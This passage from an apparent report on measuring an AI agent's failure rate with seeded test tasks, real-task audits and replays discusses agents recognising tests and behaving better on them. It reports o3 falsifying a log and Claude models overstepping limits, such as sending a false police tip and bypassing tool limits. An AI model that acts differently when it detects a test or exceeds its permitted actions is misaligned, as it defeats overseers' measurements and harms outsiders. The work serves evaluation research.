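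Other evidence is weaker. Buser and colleagues describe an earlier study of two data sets, which found a moderate correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert tests in one and none in the other. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had already advised airports to pool a lot of data and stock the system with threats representative of the items screeners are supposed to find.

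*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) helps explain why projected threats are easier. In the study, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their own airport and judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some images had visible flaws, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no terrorist would put it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

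The problem was concentrated in images of trays. Screeners found 65% of the images unrealistic when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it used a bag or suitcase. A tray with a jacket and a phone has fewer places where a bomb could plausibly be than a cluttered bag does. Seeded disputes may have a similar problem when a fictitious customer has only three orders, because there is little history for the dispute to fit into. Giving such customers longer and untidier histories would probably do more to make seeded disputes realistic than further work on the wording of the complaint.

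### Ranking and level

Seeds can thus rank agents correctly while giving the wrong failure rate for all of them, if they are easier than real tasks by about the same amount for each agent. The retailer can then use them to choose between two vendors, or to notice that Tuesday's update made the agent worse, without relying on the 2.4% figure.

In image recognition, for example, researchers spent years improving models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When another team collected a new set by the same method, the models did 11% to 14% worse on it but ranked in the same order (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*). Small differences in how the two teams gathered the pictures were apparently enough to lower the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which models are better, but not about error rates in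 general.

Those models ranged from early systems to much later ones, so the differences between them were large. A retailer typically compares two versions of the same agent, which may fail 2.4% and 2.1% of seeds. A small difference in how they handle messy requests could reverse that ranking on real tasks. If engineers shorten the agent's instructions, for example, the agent may handle clear requests better and long histories worse, and the seeds will show only the improvement.

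Seeded tasks can also overstate how much an agent improves over time. If engineers study each week's failed seeds and fix the causes, the failure rate on similar seeds will fall faster than the rate on real tasks. The rising hit rates at the airport may have had a similar cause, so I am more cautious about Buser and colleagues' suggestion that projections can measure progress over time than about their evidence on ranking. New seeds help, but the operator should also keep some old ones, because otherwise it can't tell whether the agent improved or the new seeds were easier.

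Ranking versions of an agent calls for harder seeds than estimating how often it fails at ordinary work. By a common rule of thumb, an operator needs about 36,000 seeds per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.8%. If harder seeds raise the two rates to 10% and 8%, about 3,300 per version are enough. Harder seeds avoid the ceiling effect, but the failure rate they produce is less like that of ordinary work.

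### Seeded tasks and an audit of real tasks

The operator can instead draw real tasks at random and have people judge them. Suppose reviewers read 300 real tasks from the same four weeks and find 15 failures, or 5%. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the 2,000 seeds. But the estimate from the seeds may be biased, meaning that even with an unlimited number of seeds, their failure rate would differ from the rate on real tasks.

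The expected squared error of an estimate is its squared bias plus its squared standard error. If the audit has no bias, the seeds have the smaller error only when

bias² + 0.36² < 1.26²,

which means a bias of less than about 1.2 points. In the example with messy disputes, the bias is 2.1 points, so the 300 real tasks give the better estimate.

| Bias of the seeds | Typical error of 2,000 seeds | Audited real tasks with the same typical error |
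|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 points | 3,600 |
| 0.5 points | 0.6 points | 1,200 |
| 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 420 |
| 1.2 points | 1.3 points | 300 |
| 2.1 points | 2.1 points | 100 |

With a bias of 2.1 points, sending 20,000 seeds instead of 2,000 would barely reduce the estimate's total error. A precise but wrong estimate can also do more harm than an imprecise one, because the operator has less reason to doubt it.

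The audit can be biased too. If the reviewers miss a fifth of the failures, an agent that fails 5% of tasks will appear to fail 4%. With that one-point bias in the audit, the estimate from seeded tasks could be off by nearly 1.6 points and still be as accurate as the audit's. Which method costs less per task depends on the system.

The two estimates are most useful together. If the real failure rate were 2.4%, reviewers would find 15 or more failures in 300 tasks less than one time in a hundred. The operator can therefore be fairly sure that something is wrong with the seeds, the weights or the reviewers' standards. The audit alone gives a failure rate of between about 3% and 8%.

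Adding the gap of 2.6 points to the seeded failure rate only gives back the audit's 5%, with the audit's uncertainty. The seeds add information when the operator compares failure rates for each task type separately. Suppose the audit's 15 failures were 5 of 180 refunds, 1 of 90 address changes and 9 of 30 disputes. The rates for refunds and address changes are close to those on the seeds, but the rate for disputes is 30%, compared with 9% on the seeds. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in a thousand.

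The operator can then keep the seeded rates for refunds and address changes and use the audited rate for disputes. The combined failure rate is 1.2 + 0.3 + 3.0 = 4.5%, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small sample of 30 real disputes. If reviewers read another 270 disputes and the rate stays at 30%, the standard error falls to 0.4 points.

That figure still depends on the assumption that seeded refunds are as hard as real ones, and the audit is weak evidence for this. Five failures in 180 are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Because refunds are so common, the overall rate would be 1.2 points higher if real refunds failed at 4% instead of 2%.

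*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) similarly found that, for testing software that diagnoses disease from scans, artificial images did best where real ones were scarce. It tested five classifiers on 71,037 artificial image slices and on 16,761 real ones, and treated a further 71,037 real slices as the truth. The artificial images gave the right ranking, but their accuracy about the level of performance varied. For female patients under 20, the error in a standard accuracy score was 0.002 with the artificial images and 0.114 with the small real set. Real images were better where there were enough of them. The retailer could likewise rely on seeds for a type of request that arrives twice a week and on audits for one that arrives thousands of times.

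An operator can also reuse a correction from one month to the next if it assumes that the gap between the seeded and real failure rates is stable. Suppose the seeded rate falls from 2.4% to 1.8%. The real rate is now 4.4% if it is always 2.6 points higher than the seeded rate, but 3.8% if it is always about twice as high (5 divided by 2.4). One audit can't show which assumption is right, so the operator has to repeat the audit now and then, especially after a change to the agent.

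A different combination uses no seeded tasks. An automatic grader scores every real task, people check a random sample, and the operator adds the average difference between their judgments and the grader's to the grader's overall failure rate. Suppose the grader flags 3.2% of all real tasks. In the 300 that people checked, it missed 6 of the 15 failures and wrongly flagged 2 successes, so it undercounted failures by 4, or 1.3 percentage points. The corrected rate is 4.5%, with a standard error of 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 points from the 300 human checks alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tests corrections of this kind on five collections of human labels, making a random 5% to 40% of the labels available to the correction. The method gains precision because people and the grader judge the same tasks. A seeded dispute can be paired with a real one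 only if the tester rebuilt it from a logged request and reviewers also judge the original.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose none of n seeds fails. If the failure rate on such seeds is p and failures are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies the behaviour of trained control programs, uses the same formula at 90% confidence, where 45 runs without a failure are enough to claim a rate below 5%.

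A result with no failures can be much weaker evidence than it looks. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false admissions among 20 components and correctly gives the upper limit as 13.9%. For the retailer, 2,000 seeds without a failure would leave an upper bound of 0.15%, or 75 failures in a week of 50,000 tasks. To show that the agent fails fewer than one task in 10,000, the operator would need about 30,000 seeds without a failure. That would take 60 weeks at the present rate, and the agent would almost certainly change in that time.

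In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out where such tests stop being informative. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, which most testers can manage. Telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% is much harder. A run of 520 trials without a failure is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is only weak evidence for the lower rate. Kaur writes about harmful answers to hostile prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to lost refunds.

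Testers can estimate rare failures better by sending more of the cases where they expect trouble. Suppose that 0.2% of real tasks involve an order billed in one country and delivered in another. A proportional sample of 2,000 seeds would include about four. If the tester instead sends 200 such requests and 20 fail, the estimated rate of these failures among all real tasks is 10% of 0.2%, or one in 5,000, which is about ten failures a week. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that when researchers used the same number of labels on direct sampling, most of the rare failures they were looking for never appeared.

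Seeding works only for problems the tester expects. If no seed involves two customers with the same name, 30,000 seeds without a failure don't show whether the agent would send one customer's refund to the other. The 3/n bound applies only to requests like those the tester sent. An audit of random real tasks doesn't have this limit, but reviewers still have to notice the failure, and a sample of 300 tasks usually won't include a failure that happens once in 10,000.

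A random sample of real tasks can at least indicate how much failure of undiscovered kinds remains. The idea goes back to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good on the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. A simple estimate of that chance is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the number of animals seen. If the 15 failures in the audit include six kinds that occurred only once, the chance that the next real task will produce a new kind of failure is about 6 in 300, or 2%.

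*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an upper bound for AI agents and tries it on records of people working with coding agents. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, unlike the ordinary 95% bound, which does not hold if an operator checks every week and stops at the first reassuring result. The paper also extends the bound to tests whose mix of tasks differs from real use, but the tester must know how the two differ, and nobody knows this for a kind of request that no tester has thought of.

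## Whether the agent can tell a seeded task from a real one

An agent that can tell seeded tasks from real ones may handle them differently, and weighting the results then cannot make the seeded failure rate match the real one. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its real tasks, but recognises 40% of the seeds as tests and never fails those. It fails 5% of the other 60%, so the operator measures a failure rate of 3%.

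Recognition here means that the agent rightly infers that a task is a test. An agent can also take a real customer for a tester, and will then treat that customer the way it treats a test. If the tasks that arouse suspicion are otherwise as hard as the rest, the operator underestimates the real failure rate by

(share of seeds taken for tests − share of real tasks taken for tests) × (failure rate without suspicion − failure rate with suspicion).

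In the example, the underestimate is 40% × 5%, or 2 percentage points. If the agent also mistook 5% of real customers for testers, the real failure rate would be 4.75% and the underestimate 1.75 points. The error is zero if the agent suspects seeds and real tasks equally often, or if suspicion doesn't affect its work. Seeding can also overestimate the failure rate. For example, the agent may find a seeded account suspicious because it is new and has little history, and so refuse a valid refund.

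### Noticing a test, mentioning it and acting on it

An agent can notice a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without changing its behavior. Researchers measure noticing by showing a model a trajectory and asking whether it came from a test. They measure mentioning by searching the model's reasoning and messages for remarks about being tested. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat unprompted remarks as a lower bound on how much a model notices, and its success at recognizing tests when asked as probably closer to an upper bound.

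An agent may be able to tell a test from real use even if it rarely mentions the possibility. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave several models simulated research jobs with opportunities for sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first. When the institute asked directly, the model could usually tell these jobs from real use. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is only weak evidence that it didn't suspect one, because the institute couldn't read its reasoning.

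A fall in such remarks is hard to interpret too. In March 2026, OpenAI described metagaming, its term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. In one test, its o3 model had the chance to falsify a log. Between a late stage of training and release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet say whether the model had come to behave well for the intended reasons or had merely stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. In another test, where a high score would supposedly block the model's release, both metagaming and misconduct became more common, so suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. One possible reason, suggested by Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, is that models sometimes misbehave in tests because researchers seem to be looking for misbehaviour.

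Most of this evidence is about misconduct, but most failed refunds are probably ordinary mistakes. An agent that can't understand a gift-card payment will get the refund wrong whether or not it suspects a test. Suspicion can make an agent more careful, which helps with failures such as not checking that a refund went through. The assumption that an agent never fails a task it recognises as seeded is therefore a worst case.

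### Laboratories that knew about the test

People take more care when they know they are being tested. *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* (Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards, 2020) describes two studies from the 1970s, one of 24 drug-testing laboratories and one of 10. Each compared the laboratories' results on declared test samples with their results on blind ones, which looked like routine work. In both studies, the laboratories missed more drugs in the blind samples than in the declared ones. In the first study they also reported more drugs that weren't there, but in the second they reported fewer.

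A 2001 study of blood-lead testing at two large state laboratories again found more errors on blind samples, and suggested that staff made special efforts with samples they knew to be tests. Forensic examiners also spend more time on declared tests. Neuman and colleagues call this an example of the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is watching. Declared forensic tests are often easier than casework, too, so a good score may reflect easier samples as much as extra effort.

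These laboratories had a label to go by. An agent has to work out from the task itself whether it is being tested.

### How recognisable existing tests are

An agent can easily tell most existing tests from real tasks. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took trajectories that GPT-5.2 had produced in real ChatGPT conversations and in standard evaluations, including programming tasks, competition mathematics and tests of misconduct. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each trajectory and classed it as real use or as an evaluation.

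It classified 98.9% to 100% of the trajectories from each kind of evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to write the answer to a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

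GPT-5.2 mentioned its suspicions much less often. It explicitly reasoned that its alignment was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of the trajectories from misconduct tests and in 0.018% of the real conversations. At the rate for real conversations, an operator who searched the trajectories of 500 inconspicuous seeds for such remarks would expect to find none, even if the agent had noticed that some were tests.

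The real and artificial trajectories also differed in subject. The real ones were ordinary chats, with no file attachments and no traffic from businesses or OpenAI's programming agent, while several of the evaluations were programming tasks. A detector could have scored well just by separating chats from coding exercises. A seeded refund request that arrives in the same chat window as real ones offers far fewer such clues, so I would treat 99% as pessimistic for a carefully made seed.

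### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most of the recognition problem by reusing real conversations. They pick a random user message from recent traffic and delete everything after it in the conversation. The model they are about to release then writes the next reply. A language model checks this reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing a tool's result, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model. After the release, they run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was.

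OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used replays of about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The replays looked real to GPT-5.2, which classed 5.1% of them as tests, almost the same share as for the original traffic.

Replay was good at forecasting whether a problem would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with an older method, which uses a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among changes of at least 1.5-fold, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the older method in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the five cases that separate them concerned extremist content, where the older method found no violations by any model and so couldn't predict a direction. Over all 27 changes that both methods covered, including the small ones, replay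 was right 20 times and the older method 16.

The forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of 1.5-fold. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay where it had been with the previous model, although they were closer for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. (The researchers had improved the method and revised these forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the results.)

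Replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which kept the model and the users' requests the same. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the replay system and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected.

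Tools are a harder problem because a web search may return different pages a month later, and a file the agent edited has changed. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

For about 120,000 trajectories of OpenAI staff using a programming agent, the researchers had a second language model simulate the tools' replies. They gave it the original trajectory, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only access to network services. A third model saw the real and simulated continuations side by side and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material and 49.5% when it had all of it, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Replays with the same model also gave rates of misbehaviour close to those in real use,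 which is more reassuring because a reply can look authentic and still report the wrong stock level.

Unlike seeding, replay uses real tasks, so the mix matches deployment and the model has little reason to suspect a test. But no one has recorded the correct outcome for these tasks. A grader can see from the trajectory that the agent reported a search it never made, but often can't tell whether a refund was right. Replay also covers only a single reply, on a copy of the system.

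But replay can use far more cases than seeding. According to OpenAI, it works for misbehaviour as rare as about one in 200,000 messages, which 500 seeds a week would almost never catch. Outsiders can also use replay, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's recent traffic.

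### How sure the agent can be

Even an agent that spots nearly every seed will usually be wrong when it classes a task as a test, because real tasks are so much more common. The following calculation is this report's own and uses detection rates from Williams and colleagues. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 500 seeds and 50,000 real tasks, so that about 1% of its tasks are seeds, and it classes 99% of the seeds and 5.38% of the real tasks as tests. That makes 495 seeds and 2,690 real tasks, so only about 16% of the tasks it classes as tests are seeds.

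The rarity of seeds protects the operator only if the agent has to be fairly sure a task is a seed before it changes its behaviour, and an agent may well take extra care on a 16% chance. Suppose the agent double-checks its work whenever it classes a task as a test, never fails when it does so, and otherwise fails 5% of the time. It will double-check nearly all the seeds and very few of the real tasks, so its failure rate will be 0.05% on seeds and 4.7% on real tasks.

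An agent may also misjudge how common tests are. If it assumed that half of its tasks were tests, the same evidence would make it 95% sure that it was being tested. Telling the agent that it is serving real customers may not help much. When Baek and colleagues told models this, the models still classed between 15% and 55% of the interactions as evaluations. The interactions were in fact evaluations, with prompts written by another language model, so these figures don't show how often models distrust real users.

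The stronger objection is that a seed may contain a clue that almost never occurs in real tasks. In the table, the detection rates in the first row come from Williams and colleagues, and the other rates are invented. The third row assumes that the two clues are independent.

| Clue | Share of seeds with it | Share of real tasks with it | Chance that a task with the clue is a seed |
|---|---|---|---|
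| Looks like a standard evaluation | 99% | 5.38% | 16% |
| Account less than a month old | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Both of the above | 79% | 0.54% | 60% |
| A delivery address that the tester reuses | 50% | 0.01% | 98% |

An agent can recognize a seeded task from one strong clue or several weak ones. Even an agent that remembers nothing between conversations could look up the address and find 200 accounts registered there, each with a complaint about a broken kettle. A later version could also learn the address if engineers train it on logs that include the seeds. The tester should therefore compare seeds and real tasks on everything the agent can see, including addresses, card numbers, email domains and account ages. A simple program trained to tell seeds from real tasks using these fields will often find differences that a person reading the conversations misses, much as screeners can learn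 to recognize projected threats by their visual flaws.

### The setting and the task

Souly and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can recognize a test. It can notice something unrealistic in the environment, such as tools that return implausible results or a user who doesn't write like a real one. It can also notice that the task is one people rarely ask for in real use.

To tell these apart, the institute collected records of its staff using Claude Code and had a language model summarise what the staff had asked for. It then ran the same tasks in its simulated environment and showed models pairs of trajectories, one real and one simulated. Most of the models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. When the same environment ran the sabotage tasks, the models could tell which trajectory came from a test. The reason they often gave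 was that the situation was unusually sensitive or the stakes were high.

Newer models may be harder to fool. Ahlqvist and colleagues started simulations from the first messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and asked models to compare each simulation with the original. Models would have chosen convincing simulations over the originals about half the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, simulations made with the best single technique were chosen less than 20% of the time. The two experiments used different methods as well as different models, so the gap can't all be attributed to better models. I still wouldn't rely on the earlier result for an agent built on a current model.

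Live seeding removes most of the clues in the environment, because the tools, the database and the agent's instructions are the real ones. The remaining clues are in what the tester supplies, mainly the customer's messages and the account history. The task itself can also suggest a test, even in a live system. A request to return a damaged kettle is unremarkable, but a customer who asks for another customer's address, or who calmly sets out a dispute that depends on three clauses of the policy, may look like a test.

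Souly and colleagues point out that suspicion caused by a task matters less if the same task occurs in real use, since it will arouse the same suspicion there. So the two terms in the first bracket of the formula should nearly cancel for ordinary refunds drawn from the log in their natural proportions. The problem is greatest for rare and alarming requests, which testers deliberately send more often than customers do. If nineteen of the twenty such requests the agent sees in a week are seeds, it would be right to suspect each of them.

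### Making seeds harder to recognise

Rebuilding logged requests around fictitious customers gives the tester realistic wording and the right mix of tasks. The tester can then change one fact to make the correct outcome certain, for example by moving the delivery date from 12 days ago to 41. But the changed fact has to agree with everything else in the task. If the original customer wrote that a kettle "came last Tuesday", the new date contradicts that message, which may reveal that the task is seeded and make the answer key wrong.

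A tester can also add a test to the end of a real trajectory, so that the agent faces a realistic history. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a method called LURE that does this with records of people using agents. The retailer could copy a long conversation about a late delivery and add a request to refund a kettle, with a matching order in the database. The tester has to use a copy because they can't write in a real customer's conversation. The new request may stand out if it is tidier than the earlier messages.

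Running the agent inside its real software makes tests away from the live system look somewhat more real. Ahlqvist and colleagues put models inside the programming tools they normally run in, such as Claude Code, while another model still simulated the user and the command results. The share of comparisons in which a test looked more real than a genuine session rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The models mentioned being tested about as often as before. A task seeded in the live system also has real command results, so it should do better, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

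The same researchers had a copy of the tested model criticise each simulated message and choose the most realistic version. With Sonnet 4.6, this raised the share of wins from 10% to 26% across a broader set of tests. However, the tests drifted from their purpose, especially when GPT-5.5 supplied the criticism. A retailer that lets a model revise its seeds has to check each one against the answer key again, because a more natural message may no longer include the fact that decides the case. Using the tested model for these revisions also lets it influence its own test, although the researchers saw no sign that any model exploited this.

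Removing obvious giveaways from the wording takes little effort, but it probably helps less with larger models. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why they judged a prompt to be a test. In the smallest, more than 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details. In models of around 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), this fell to about 60%, and more of the reasons concerned the purpose of the request or a benchmark the model remembered. Rewriting the prompts changed the model's judgment in 56% of cases for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and in 40.5% for the 12-billion-parameter version. All of these models are much smaller than those companies usually build agents on, and the reasons a model gives aren't always what led to its judgment.

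Templates also become easier to recognize with reuse. Fifty seeds with the same structure form a pattern even if the names and products change, and training the next version of the agent on its logs may teach it that pattern. The tester should limit how often each template appears, retire it after a set number of uses, and keep all seeds out of the training data. The few old seeds that the operator keeps for comparisons over time need the most protection, since they have had the most time to leak into that data.

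### Measuring recognition

The operator can check how well these measures have worked by mixing seeds with real tasks and asking a separate copy of the agent's model which are tests. Suppose the copy labels 24 of 200 seeds (12%) and 10 of 200 real tasks (5%) as tests, and the agent's measured failure rate on the seeds is 4.4%. If suspicion makes no difference, the failure rate on real tasks is also 4.4%. If the agent never fails a task it suspects is a test, its failure rate on the other tasks is 4.4% / 0.88 = 5%, and its rate on real tasks is 95% of that, or 4.75%. Recognition at this level could therefore make the measured rate lower than the real one by only about a third of a percentage point.

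With 200 tasks of each kind, the 7-point difference in suspicion could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. The copy should also have the same access to the customer database as the agent, or it will miss clues such as the reused address. Seeds and real tasks must be of the same types, because otherwise the copy may just be telling disputes from refunds. And because the question suggests that a task might be a test, the copy will probably notice more than the agent does at work.

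An operator can also measure how suspicion affects the agent's failure rate by repeating the laboratories' comparison. It sends 2,000 seeds and adds a note to a random half of them saying that the task is a test. If the agent fails 4% of each half, the note probably changes the failure rate by less than 2 percentage points in either direction. If it fails 1% of the labelled seeds and 4% of the unlabelled ones, the agent can do better than it usually does, and any clue left in the unlabelled seeds is lowering the measured failure rate.

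## Side effects and cost in a live system

An agent handles a seeded task with its real tools, so the task can move money, ship goods, send email to strangers and take employees' time away from waiting customers.

### A seeded refund that goes wrong

Suppose the tester sends the request about the $38 kettle after the usual preparations, including a script to reverse the refund afterwards. This time the agent offers a replacement, and the program playing the customer accepts. The answer key allows a replacement, but the clean-up script can't undo one because its author planned only for refunds.

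The warehouse packs a kettle that afternoon, and a courier takes it to the address on the account. The tester had picked a street and number that would pass the website's address check, so somebody lives there. The agent has also emailed the manufacturer about a damaged unit, and an employee there opens a quality complaint. In its notes for later conversations, the agent records that this kettle often arrives broken and that customers needn't send a photograph. For the next week, it doesn't ask real customers for a photograph either.

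That night the script looks for a refund, finds none and marks the seed as cleaned up. By the answer key, the agent passed.

The tester can correct the stock count and write off the kettle, but can't unsend the email. Once somebody finds the note, deleting it is easy, but finding the real refunds that the agent approved because of it is much harder. Until the note is deleted, the seeds are changing the failure rate they are supposed to measure. Seeds left in the training data can also change the failure rate of the agent's next version.

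Even when seeds are rare overall, they can badly distort the figures for a single product. If 12 of the week's seeded refunds are for one model of kettle, and real customers return four that week, three-quarters of its recorded returns are fictitious.

### The Houston programme

The fullest account of planting cases in live work comes from the Houston Forensic Science Center, whose firearms tests Neuman and colleagues described. Few laboratories do anything similar. According to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, 98% of forensic laboratories surveyed in 2014 ran some kind of proficiency test, but only 10% ran blind ones. When CSAFE asked laboratory managers about the obstacles to blind testing, they mentioned cost, the difficulty of making realistic cases, and the risk of releasing a test result as a real one.

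*Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston's laboratory creates mock cases. A Quality Division prepares them. It is separate from the sections it tests and reports directly to the laboratory's executives. Each case starts with a worksheet containing a name and birth date from a fake-name website, a Houston address from an online map, and an offence dated shortly before the submission. The case number comes from the police department's records system. Staff then take the mock evidence to the police property room, where it gets a barcode like any other evidence.

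Analysts can see which officer requested the work, so each test request has to carry a real officer's name. Several officers let the division file requests in their names. The division tells the officer about each request after filing it, because an officer who had never heard of the case might give the test away if an analyst called with a question.

When the Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) announced the programme in September 2015, it had just started with blood samples and planned to add four more disciplines by July 2016. Drugs and firearms started that December, but biology and the first fingerprint tests did not start until October 2016, and fingerprint comparisons not until November 2017. By 2018 the target was 5% of each section's monthly caseload, or about 71 mock cases a month in total. Hundl and colleagues considered this enough to collect data on error rates without overloading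 the analysts.

The division submitted 973 cases between September 2015 and the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised 51 as tests. In 40 of the completed cases, the examiners knew from the start that it was an exercise. Excluding those, the recognition rate was 51 of 861, or about 6%. It was 11% for drugs and 3% for blood samples.

These are only the cases that analysts reported. Analysts had some reason to report them, since a correct guess earned a Starbucks gift card and a wrong one cost a dollar. The researchers say the reward made analysts hyperaware of the programme, so people without such a reward might have noticed fewer cases.

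Many of the clues that a case was a test were small. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the division's staff began writing messily or with the wrong hand. Several blood kits had consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody using it would put their fingers. One examiner thought a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called it a test, although she had never handled that gun. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) quotes Peter Stout, the laboratory's director, as saying that real evidence is likely to be "decayed, smelly, sticky, foul and unusual", which makes it hard to imitate.

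In another case, the item's custody record named the Quality Division, so the clue came from how staff had handled the test. An AI agent could very easily find the same kind of clue. If the "created by" field on the order for the fictitious kettle contains the test team's name, careful wording of what the customer says won't hide the test.

The laboratory rated all 901 completed cases as satisfactory. Some results differed from the expected answer, but the researchers traced these to the testers. The division had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, for example, and the analyst correctly reported both. The programme also exposed faults that the ratings didn't reflect. On one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third check.

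### What Houston's containment left untested

A mock fingerprint or DNA profile in a national database could turn up in a real investigation. For its mock fingerprints, the division uses prints from staff volunteers and stores them in the local database under five fictitious names. State and federal databases hold the same prints under the employees' real names, because every employee registers when hired. A search of those databases could therefore identify the supposed burglar as a laboratory employee.

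To prevent this, the division limits its fingerprint cases to burglaries, car thefts and other non-violent property crimes, because the laboratory normally searches prints from those crimes only locally. The programme therefore doesn't test prints from violent crimes or any search of the state and federal databases.

In DNA testing, by contrast, analysts compare every unknown profile with an internal list that includes the laboratory's staff and the samples it has bought. This check keeps mock profiles out of CODIS, the national DNA database. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that it also limits the test to analysis and interpretation. Mock cases therefore can't reveal errors in entering profiles into CODIS.

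### When test activity reaches outsiders

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes tests that reached outsiders, though they were not part of a seeding programme. Claude acted on real websites in ways the company hadn't intended. It ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its page-fetching tool.

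On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a web form to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. When it reached a page about the murder, it claimed to have seen somebody who matched the description near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid submitting forms.

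Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective, for reasons the police didn't explain, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on the tip not reaching one.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case the model also submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that tests left 20 visa applications on a State Department site, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them when the applications came to light.

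Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. But Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company didn't say how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs went wrong. An operator therefore can't use the report to estimate how often to expect such accidents. The report does show that they happened through a gap in the list of forbidden actions, much like the gap in the clean-up script that covered only refunds.

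The company has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring works. That is very effective containment, but an operator testing a live agent can't cut it off from the systems it works in.

### Containment for agents

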